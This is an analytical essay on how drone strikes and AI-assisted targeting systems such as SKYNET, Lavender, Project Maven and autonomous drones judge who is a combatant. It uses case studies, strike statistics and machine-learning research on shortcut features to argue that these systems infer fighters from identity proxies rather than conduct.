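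| Inadequate | Men of military age in an area of terrorist activity, consorting with militants, armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls, a "suspicious" compound in such an area | They describe presence, company, sex or age |

A pickup truck carrying armed men could match two different signatures. The men are a lawful target if the attacker has evidence that they are driving to the front for a specific hostile purpose, but not if it knows only that they are armed and in al-Qaeda's territory. Heller pointed out in a lecture, summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), that nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons.

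Some of the signatures that Heller accepted are also open to doubt. He reasoned that weapons and the vehicles carrying them are military objectives, so an attacker may strike the truck. But a person who is "transporting weapons" or "handling explosives" has not necessarily lost protection from attack, as the ICRC's examples of ammunition drivers and bomb-makers show.

Heller was more pessimistic about the second question. He said that to confirm someone belongs to an armed group, analysts have to follow that person over time and also use intercepted communications and human sources. Signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-level militants, who seldom justify that much effort. The most controversial strikes were also in places such as Pakistan's tribal areas, where the United States was unlikely to have such sources.

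His classification has an unavoidable weakness because its fourteen signatures are phrases from newspapers. The CIA's actual criteria may have been more detailed, and analysts may have had to find "consorting with known militants" together with several other signs. Officials described the intelligence as thorough, and one told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the CIA made sure these were people "whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". If that was the practice, it was close to what the ICRC means by conclusive behaviour, but nobody outside the government can check this without the criteria or the evidence.

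### Military-age males

"Military-age male" is the signature that relies most plainly on identity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, soldiers in Afghanistan could require biometric scans of "fighting-age" males, meaning those aged 15 to 70. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, described the drone programme's criterion more narrowly as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".

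In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless there was "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". Officials called this simple logic, since people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, "are probably up to no good". Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) treated the Times passage as the administration's definition of a combatant for signature strikes. But the passage is about counting the dead, and a government could count this way while choosing its targets more carefully. According to PeaceWomen, an official later defended a narrower version, saying the report was "not wrong" about fighting-age men in a house where the United States knew people were building explosives.

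That case is easier to defend because it begins with an act, the bomb-making, and extends it to the others in the house, but it may still be wrong about a brother who lives there. Even if the rule applied only to counting, it would have made errors harder to find. The records would list three farmers killed in a strike as militants unless somebody went to a remote valley and proved otherwise, so the analysts would have no reason to doubt the signature they had used.

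### The near-certainty standard and later rules

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The rules did not require officials to know the target's name. Utah Public Radio (2016) quotes the declassified text, which allowed the target to be either an identified high-value terrorist or some "other lawful terrorist target". The text addressed the previous year's reporting by stating that men of military age could be non-combatants and that being near a target did not make them combatants.

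Raman and colleagues estimated the standard's effect in Pakistan by looking for a sudden change in civilian deaths. They used a database that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports, official statements and press releases. They found a drop about two years before Obama's speech, which is when officials told them the government had begun to apply the standard. Civilian deaths fell by 12 a month, or 2 per strike, and the researchers calculated that the policy had prevented 320 deaths. Their method cannot easily separate the standard's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. Still, the drop is large, and it suggests that demanding more evidence can save lives without any new means of recognising fighters.

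They also concluded that strikes had come to kill only their intended targets, which was not always true. In January 2015, after weeks of aerial surveillance, CIA analysts decided that al-Qaeda militants were using a compound and that exactly four people were inside. According to press accounts quoted in emptywheel's *Brennan's Addiction to Signature Strikes Killed Weinstein*, officers watched people pull six bodies from the rubble after the strike. Two were hostages whom the analysts had never seen, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

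President Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017, as the Nuhanovic Foundation notes, and reportedly dropped the requirement that a target pose a continuing, imminent threat, which allowed strikes on low-level fighters. Biden administration officials who reviewed the Trump rules in 2021 told reporters that some of the plans under them had kept the standard of near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but required only reasonable certainty for civilian men. In 2022 President Biden tightened the rules again and required presidential approval before officials added anyone to the target list. The second Trump administration loosened them in early 2025, giving commanders more authority to approve strikes and widening the range of people they could target.

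Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked boats that it says carry drugs. Just Security's *The Many Ways in Which the September 2 Caribbean Strike was Unlawful* argues that the first of these attacks appears to have broken several legal prohibitions. Smuggling is conduct that a camera might record, but people who smuggle drugs for profit are not acting to help one side in a war against another, so under the ICRC's test they are not taking a direct part in hostilities.

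### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Obama's 2013 standard did not apply to the battlefield in Afghanistan, where US forces made two of the best-documented errors of this kind. Both were officially strikes in self-defence, but in each case the attackers targeted strangers based on what they saw them do. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, reconstructed the first strike from an almost complete transcript of what the drone crew said and from the interviews in the US Army's inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale.

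At three in the morning a US special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted. Intercepted radio messages called on fighters to prepare an attack, and the crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. It was reasonable to suspect them, but the crew could not establish that they were hostile, so it asked for a Predator drone with a better camera. The Predator's crew, in Nevada, watched the vehicles for almost four hours while image analysts in Florida studied the same video.

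Under the rules of engagement, the Americans could attack if the people in the vehicles showed hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. A 2005 change to the rules specified that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The attackers also needed "reasonable certainty" that they were attacking a legitimate military target. These tests concern behaviour and do not mention age, sex or religion.

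At 5:40 the crew saw a scuffle outside one of the vehicles and reported a potential use of human shields. About twenty minutes later the passengers got out and prayed. "This is definitely it, this is their force," the pilot said. "Praying? I mean seriously, that's what they do." When the vehicles turned west, away from the village, the Americans described this as flanking, an attempt to get round the side of the special forces team.

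The crew thought it saw three rifles, and the analysts in Florida agreed. Where it could not see weapons, it suspected the passengers were hiding them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each man's chest, and the pilot said Afghans wrapped things up in their clothes so that drones could not identify them. The crew had been calling the passengers "individuals" and "guys", but began to call them MAMs (military-age males). When the analysts in Florida reported children, the crew disputed it, and after some negotiation the description changed to "adolescents". The air controller with the ground team remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

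At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which had been driving west for nearly three hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod. The survivors did not try to flee or fight. Within six minutes someone reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes children. There were no weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban have persecuted, and they had travelled together and in the dark because they feared the Taliban. Village elders counted 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16.

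The crew assumed throughout that this was a Taliban force, and hardly anything the passengers could have done would have cleared them. An act is evidence of hostility only to the extent that hostile people do it more often than peaceful ones, so praying at dawn is almost no evidence in a country where both do it. Driving away from the American soldiers for three hours should have counted against the assumption, but the crew described it in military terms. They even took the lack of visible weapons as a sign of concealment.

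McHale's report severely criticised the crew but found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes its finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. Holder argues that the crew had already decided it wanted a strike and so looked for what the rules required, namely weapons, adult men and a tactical manoeuvre, though he does not think it was lying. He adds that the investigators never criticised the crew for failing to ask whether the passengers were combatants at all. That seems a little unfair, given what McHale wrote about ignored information, but Holder is right that the crew's way of working turned ordinary acts into a case for hostile intent.

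### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, shortly after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces were watching for a second attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and a drone spotted one. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, 43, who worked for an American food charity and had applied to move to the United States.

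Operators followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. They interpreted his stops as the rounds of an Islamic State operative, and the containers he and other men loaded into the car as explosives. Reporters who retraced his day found that he had been collecting colleagues and a laptop, and that the containers held water for his family. When he drove into his courtyard, a commander in Kabul ordered the strike, which killed ten people. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin, and five more children aged two to seven.

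According to Gnych and Purkiss (2021) of the monitoring group Airwars, the military at first called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike", but admitted the mistake on 17 September after several news organisations had investigated. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike, and his team interviewed 29 people. His full report is classified, but Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he publicly blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He also thought it "not unreasonable" to have mistaken Ahmadi's car for the one in the intelligence, according to Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that the strike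 team missed evidence of a child at the site in video from two minutes before the launch.

The operators' mistake in Kabul began with the car. Once they believed it was the right one, they thought a man loading containers was loading a bomb. The same act by the driver of another Corolla would not have interested them. In Uruzgan the crew started from a category of person, and referred to it openly when they talked about prayer and military-age males. In both cases the watchers were applying a test of behaviour, a threat of imminent attack, but they judged mostly by who they believed the people were.

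Better cameras or a good image classifier might have corrected some of the errors, such as those about the rifles and the children. But the crew over Uruzgan was right that the passengers had prayed and driven west, and the operators in Kabul were right that men had put containers into a car. A program that recognised these acts perfectly would have provided the same information, and a person or another program would still have had to decide what it meant.

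Two disasters cannot show how often analysts make this substitution. They became public because they went wrong, and Holder knows of no comparable transcript from a drone strike that went right. He notes that the Uruzgan investigators treated most of the crew's methods as normal practice, which is some reason to think the methods were not unique to that strike. Said recommended checks on confirmation bias and better communication. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* considers his proposals modest and notes that he limited them to self-defence strikes against imminent threats.

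## What fielded targeting systems classify

Armed forces already use software for some of the work that analysts did by eye over Uruzgan and Kabul. Some programs score people from their phone and movement records, and others find people or vehicles in images. The programs' owners have published little about them, so the quality of the evidence varies widely.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What the output names | Basis of the public account |
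|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET (United States) | Phone records from Pakistan | A ranking of phones by their likeness to couriers' phones | A role, inferred from travel and phone habits | The agency's own leaked slides |
| Lavender (Israel) | Data on residents of Gaza | A rating from 1 to 100 | A status: operative of an armed group's military wing | Anonymous Israeli sources, whom the army disputes |
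| Project Maven (United States) | Drone video, satellite images, radar | Detected people, vehicles and buildings | An object | Officials' remarks and a journalist's book |
| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Sensor data from a chosen area | Targets inside that area | A kind of target, in a place | A manufacturer's remarks and press reports |

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed SKYNET to look for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces agency slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts asked whether they could use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". They had metadata (records of calls and locations, but not the content of the calls) for about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, and they described each phone by up to 80 features. They singled out one feature, the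 number of different cell towers a phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people.

The positive examples were seven phones belonging to known couriers. For negative examples, the analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it came to the average. When they set the threshold to catch half the couriers, the method also flagged 20% of the random phones.

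The analysts got much better results with a random forest, which scores each phone by combining the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the phone's features. They trained it on six of the seven couriers at a time and checked whether it could find the seventh. At a threshold that again caught half the couriers, it flagged only 0.18% of the random phones. To get more positive examples, they collected mobile numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Training on these as well reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

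Even these low error rates would produce many false matches, because the program had to search 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18% of them is about 99,000, and 0.008% is 4,400. If Pakistan had a thousand such couriers, the better version would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so roughly nine out of ten people it flagged would not be couriers.

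Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told reporters that the results were worthless if the agency had trained and tested the program on the same records. The slides suggest that the agency avoided this with the couriers by holding each one out of training in turn, but it may have trained and tested on the same random phones. The small number of couriers is a more certain problem, because "half of them" means three or four people.

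The analysts also ran the program on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring ones the agency was already monitoring. A random selection of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. The version trained on the seven couriers found 5, and the version that added phones from the reports found 21, which the analysts took as a sign that they were "on the right track". Both versions did better than chance, so the program had clearly learned something. But the agency had chosen which phones to monitor, so the count measures agreement with its earlier suspicions. The second version did slightly worse than the first on a separate measure of how near the top the known couriers ranked, though with only seven couriers the difference could easily be noise.

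The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide calls him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so he had apparently been labelled before the program scored his phone. The program was arguably right about his behaviour, since he did travel to meet al-Qaeda's leaders and received their tapes. If he was only a journalist, as he and his colleagues say, the error was to infer from this behaviour that he worked for al-Qaeda.

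A second set of slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) lists the courier classifier among other tools. Others searched for people who often switched off their phones, swapped handsets, took only incoming calls, or shared contacts with suspects. These are habits and associations, not hostile acts. A human analyst then reviewed the travel reports and set priorities. Even a correctly identified courier might not be a lawful target on the ICRC's reading. He may be taking part in a particular attack if he is delivering orders for it, but not if he is carrying a leader's letters to the leader's family.

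Whether SKYNET contributed to drone strikes is disputed. Ars Technica argued in 2016 that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and possibly led to their deaths. The article quoted Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, who had said that "we kill people based on metadata". The slides are good evidence of an experiment in surveillance, but neither set shows that anyone used the scores to choose whom to kill, so the connection to strikes is conjecture. The analysts called their findings preliminary, and a courier can be more useful alive, as when the CIA tracked one to find bin Laden. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program.

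### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, made the Lavender system public. The investigation relied on unnamed Israeli sources, who said the army had depended on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Lavender's formal purpose was to mark suspected operatives in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. According to the investigation, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

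Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, summarises how Israel's Lavender system reportedly worked, while cautioning that the facts are disputed. In this account, the system rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a chosen threshold as a target. An officer then checked only whether the person was male. If the person was a woman, the officer assumed the system had made a mistake, because neither Hamas nor Palestinian Islamic Jihad had any known female operatives. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man reached his home, and the army then attacked the home.

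The investigation also reported that developers trained the system on information about known operatives, and that the system then searched the population for people with similar characteristics. One source objected that the developers had used "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. The investigation took examples of these characteristics from a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, who suggested being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Only changing phones is conduct rather than association, and many people do it for reasons unrelated to fighting.

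Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%. If that rate applies to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were misidentified. An error here meant a person who lacked the expected connection to a group. A man who did paperwork for the military wing would count as a correct identification. Israel would regard him as a lawful target, but the ICRC would first ask whether he had a continuous combat function.

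Officers had little chance of catching the errors. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which a source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence, which makes it easy to defer to the machine. Their only safeguard against errors caused by other identity proxies was reportedly to check the target's sex, which is itself an identity proxy. That check would reveal an error only when the system had flagged a woman.

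Attacking people at home made the classification more important. The law allows an attack on a sleeping fighter if the expected harm to his family and neighbours is not excessive, but on the ICRC's reading it protects a sleeping civilian who only sometimes helps the fighters. Watching a man at home would not help the attackers tell which he was.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the army's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The article adds that the army does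 not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

A database that cross-references sources could also produce ratings, so the two accounts may partly describe the same software. They conflict on whether it predicted membership and whether officers investigated before they approved an attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the army's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy, but added that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

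### Labels drawn from earlier targeting

Both SKYNET's slides and the reports about Lavender describe programs that learned from people whom an intelligence service had already singled out. A classifier trained in this way estimates how likely the service is to list a person, which is different from how likely that person is to be a fighter. For someone with features *x*, the two are related as follows:

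P(listed | *x*) = P(fighter | *x*) × P(listed | fighter, *x*) + P(not fighter | *x*) × P(listed | not fighter, *x*)

An attacker wants to know the first factor on the right. The factors that begin with P(listed) depend on where analysts looked and what made them suspicious.

Suppose two valleys each have 1,000 men, of whom 50 are fighters. Analysts watch the first valley closely and list 40 of its fighters, along with 38 other men by mistake. They hardly watch the second valley, where they list 5 fighters and 1 other man. A classifier trained on these lists, with valley as its only input, will score each man in the first valley 0.078 and each man in the second 0.006. A man in the first valley gets a score 13 times as high, although he is no more likely to be a fighter.

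More examples of the same kind would not help, because the program would only learn the analysts' habits more precisely. Testing it on held-out names from the same list would not reveal the problem, since those names reflect the same habits. If the service responds to the scores by watching the first valley even more closely, it will find more suspects there and add them to the next round of training data.

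The SKYNET slides describe analysts adding training examples from phones that other analysts had mentioned in reports about couriers. They kept only the phones whose travel already looked interesting, so a program trained on them was bound to find such travel significant. The program then placed more of the phones the NSA was monitoring near the top of its ranking, and the analysts counted this as success.

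Records of past strikes would make even worse labels. The Obama administration reportedly counted military-age males killed in strikes as combatants. If developers trained a program on those records, three farmers killed beside a militant would be labeled as combatants, and the program would learn to classify men near militants as militants. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a system on those records.

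Earlier decisions can still be useful labels if they rest on good evidence about conduct. Suppose analysts list only men they have heard accept orders to attack. The list would be a fair record of who has a combat role. But a program given only phone records would learn whatever the listed men's phones have in common, rather than how to recognise the orders. It might pick out phones that use the cell tower near the men's camp, which also serves the neighbouring village.

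### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance, started from images instead of lists of people. Its software finds objects in drone video, satellite images and radar data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, dates the project's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the detections with other data on a single screen for the people who choose targets.

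Developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi describes the models as recognising "enemy personnel and vehicles", but a program cannot identify a vehicle as the enemy's from an image unless the vehicle looks distinctive, as a tank does. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that US forces supplied a basic version for use in Ukraine to help find Russian military vehicles, people and buildings. Recognising a Russian model of tank there would be nearly enough to identify a military objective, but recognising a man or a pickup truck in Somalia would give very little indication of whether either belonged to the enemy.

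In 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who ordered the attack judged it hostile, perhaps only because it was 300 metres from the raid.

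The reported accuracy figures also concern detection. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of Shabibi's study in The Intercept, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Airwars gives a similar figure for deserts where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and says that snow, dense foliage and decoys also make detection harder. Engineers call such a gap between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. Overcoming it would help a model find more of the trucks in a desert, but would not help it tell who was in them.

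A person decides whether to attack what Maven finds, but may not have long to decide. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency that runs Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He also said a team of 20 using Maven and Palantir's system had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to review each one.

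Outsiders cannot calculate how often this goes wrong, and the military may not be able to either. After US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later admitted killing one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Al-Rawi's family said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the missile hit it. If the car was the target, he may have been a bystander whom no person or program had classified.

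Early reports also linked AI to the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 175 people, most of them girls. Much of the coverage focused on whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which is part of Palantir's system, had chosen the school. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and blames decisions people made over many years. *following up on bombing of al minab* (2026), a blog post about Baker's article, says the school had stayed on a target list for a decade. On this account, no classifier caused the error, but a classifier trained on that list would have learned to repeat it.

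### The Airwars study of Somalia

In a study published in November 2026, Shabibi tried to find out whether Maven changed the harm to civilians. Airwars has tracked reported US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
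| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher number of deaths per strike for about 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is a change from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to just over 30 of 153. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

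One would expect a system meant to find targets faster to lead to more strikes, but the rules for strikes had also changed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that in March 2017 President Trump signed a directive designating parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, US forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States, but afterwards they could kill anyone they judged to be a member. They no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

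Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without the software. In Pakistan, deaths fell sharply when the Obama administration tightened its standard of proof. The comparison in Somalia is harder still because the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. Shabibi had no comparison country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced, and the Pentagon has not said which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Bot Mutiny reports that the study acknowledges that establishing AI's role across a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

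The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Maven made strikes deadlier. It is only weak evidence against the claim that Maven protected civilians, because looser rules could also have hidden an improvement. Palantir replied that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians, but The Intercept found no evidence of such a benefit. The figures also don't distinguish victims who were mistaken for fighters from those killed because they were near a correctly identified target.

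### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Maven leaves the attack to people, whereas some drones in Ukraine have reportedly selected and attacked targets by themselves. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack in which ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in this way. The article argues for a new treaty and relies on press reports, one of which calls the attack a one-time test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that operators need only launch the drones to know that "everything will be dead" inside the zone they have picked. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and no public account describes what the AI had learned to recognise or how often it was mistaken.

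In such an attack, the operator makes the most important classification before launch by choosing the area. Anyone inside it counts as an enemy because of where they are. This can be a reasonable inference, because few civilians remain in a field between two armies. Being there may be better evidence that someone is a soldier than carrying a rifle is in South Sudan. The inference weakens as the area grows to include a village or a road that people use to flee.

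Even if an area is chosen perfectly, a person's location inside it does not show whether he has stopped fighting. The law protects a soldier who is lying wounded or has put up his hands, though he may be in the same place as he was a minute earlier, when he was still fighting. It also protects a medic who has come to help him. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones would kill all of them.

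Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes the deaths of three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026, citing reports in the New York Times and the Guardian. Russian operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic analysis found that it was flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

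If that account is right, the drone's operators had chosen a type of object, tanks, as its target, and the drone did not mistake the three people for combatants. The deaths resulted from a navigation failure. A better classifier of human conduct would have made no difference unless the drone's designers had also made it check for people nearby and turn away.

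## Why classifiers learn identity when it predicts conduct

Suppose developers have better labels than those used to train SKYNET and, reportedly, Lavender. They collect ten thousand drone clips, and investigators establish what each person was doing, so every label is correct. A classifier trained on these clips may still sort people by their clothes.

A classifier can learn to use any feature that lowers its average penalty for errors in training. If most of the people who were attacking someone in the training data also wore combat dress, the classifier can get most of the labels right by recognising combat dress. Clothes are also easier to recognise than conduct, because one sharp frame shows them, while it may take several seconds of video to tell a man who is aiming a rifle from one who is moving it to his other shoulder. Combat dress would then be a shortcut feature, which is a feature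 that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what the developers wanted the classifier to learn.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In every training picture, a star was at the top right or bottom left, and a moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures where position no longer predicted shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked as rules on the original pictures, so testing the network on similar held-out pictures could not show which rule it was using.

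"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia for hospitals where it was common. A classifier that scores men by the valley they live in likewise uses location in place of evidence about each man.

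### When appearance is the better predictor

Even the most accurate program possible can have this fault, so poor training isn't always the cause. In a hypothetical set of clips, half show fighters attacking someone and half show civilians doing something harmless. The program gets two readings from each clip. The first is whether the person looks like a fighter, which matches his conduct in 95% of cases. The second is a direct but noisy reading of his conduct, based on his movements, and it is right in 90% of cases. The errors in the two readings are independent.

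The best way to combine independent readings is to add up their log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the reading is right:

appearance: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

conduct: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

Each number is positive if the reading suggests a fighter and negative if it suggests a civilian. When both appearance and conduct suggest a fighter, the total is 5.14 and the score is 0.99. For a man who looks like a fighter but moves like someone doing harmless work, the total is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 and the score is 0.68. For a man in ordinary clothes who seems to be firing at someone, the total is −0.74 and the score is 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the program therefore classifies by appearance whenever the two disagree. This is the right choice if the aim is accuracy, because appearance is correct in 68% of those disagreements.

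The table compares this program with one that uses only the conduct reading and one that flags a person only when both readings point to a fighter.

| Rule | Accuracy on the original clips | Accuracy where appearance matches conduct only 60% of the time | Accuracy on civilians who look like fighters | Civilians wrongly flagged out of 500, original clips | The same, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
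| Appearance decides | 95% | 60% | 0% | 25 | 200 |
| Conduct reading decides | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50 | 50 |
| Both must point to a fighter | 92.5% | 75% | 90% | 2 or 3 | 20 |

On the original clips, the first program performs better than the second and flags fewer civilians. But the 25 civilians it flags are exactly those who look like fighters. It would flag a herder with a rifle however clearly he was herding, and it would flag him again the next day.

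The first program also does badly when appearance becomes less informative, which can happen quickly in war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a change of uniform. The fighting may also move to a district where herders carry rifles. Fighters can change their clothes whenever they like and still carry out attacks, so conduct is a more stable sign than appearance.

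The third rule uses the same scores as the first with a threshold of 0.9. It spares nearly all the civilians, but it misses every fighter who looks like a civilian and a tenth of the other fighters. A cautious threshold can therefore partly offset the reliance on appearance. It works here because the program in the example has a usable conduct reading and the ideal weight for it. But a network that learns from pixels may give conduct far less weight than 2.20.

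The conclusion would also reverse if the conduct reading became accurate enough. At 96% accuracy, its log-odds would be 3.18, and the most accurate program would follow conduct without special measures. Whether developers need such measures therefore depends partly on how well machines recognise actions.

### Worst-group accuracy

The classifier is 95% accurate on average but 0% accurate on civilians who look like fighters. Because average accuracy can be high despite such a failure, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the classifier handles worst.

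In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds that closely resembles the invented clips. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56, so it had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

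The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger when the shortcut was itself an identity proxy. Networks were trained to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so a network could do well by treating "male" as evidence of dark hair. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst-performing group was 41.1%. Hair colour is plainly visible in most of these photographs and is surely easier to see than what a man on a road is doing.

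Shortcuts also arise without anyone constructing them. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from fixed, motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days and on pictures of the same kinds of animals from nine other cameras in the region. The classifier was wrong about 19% of pictures from the familiar cameras and 41% from the new ones.

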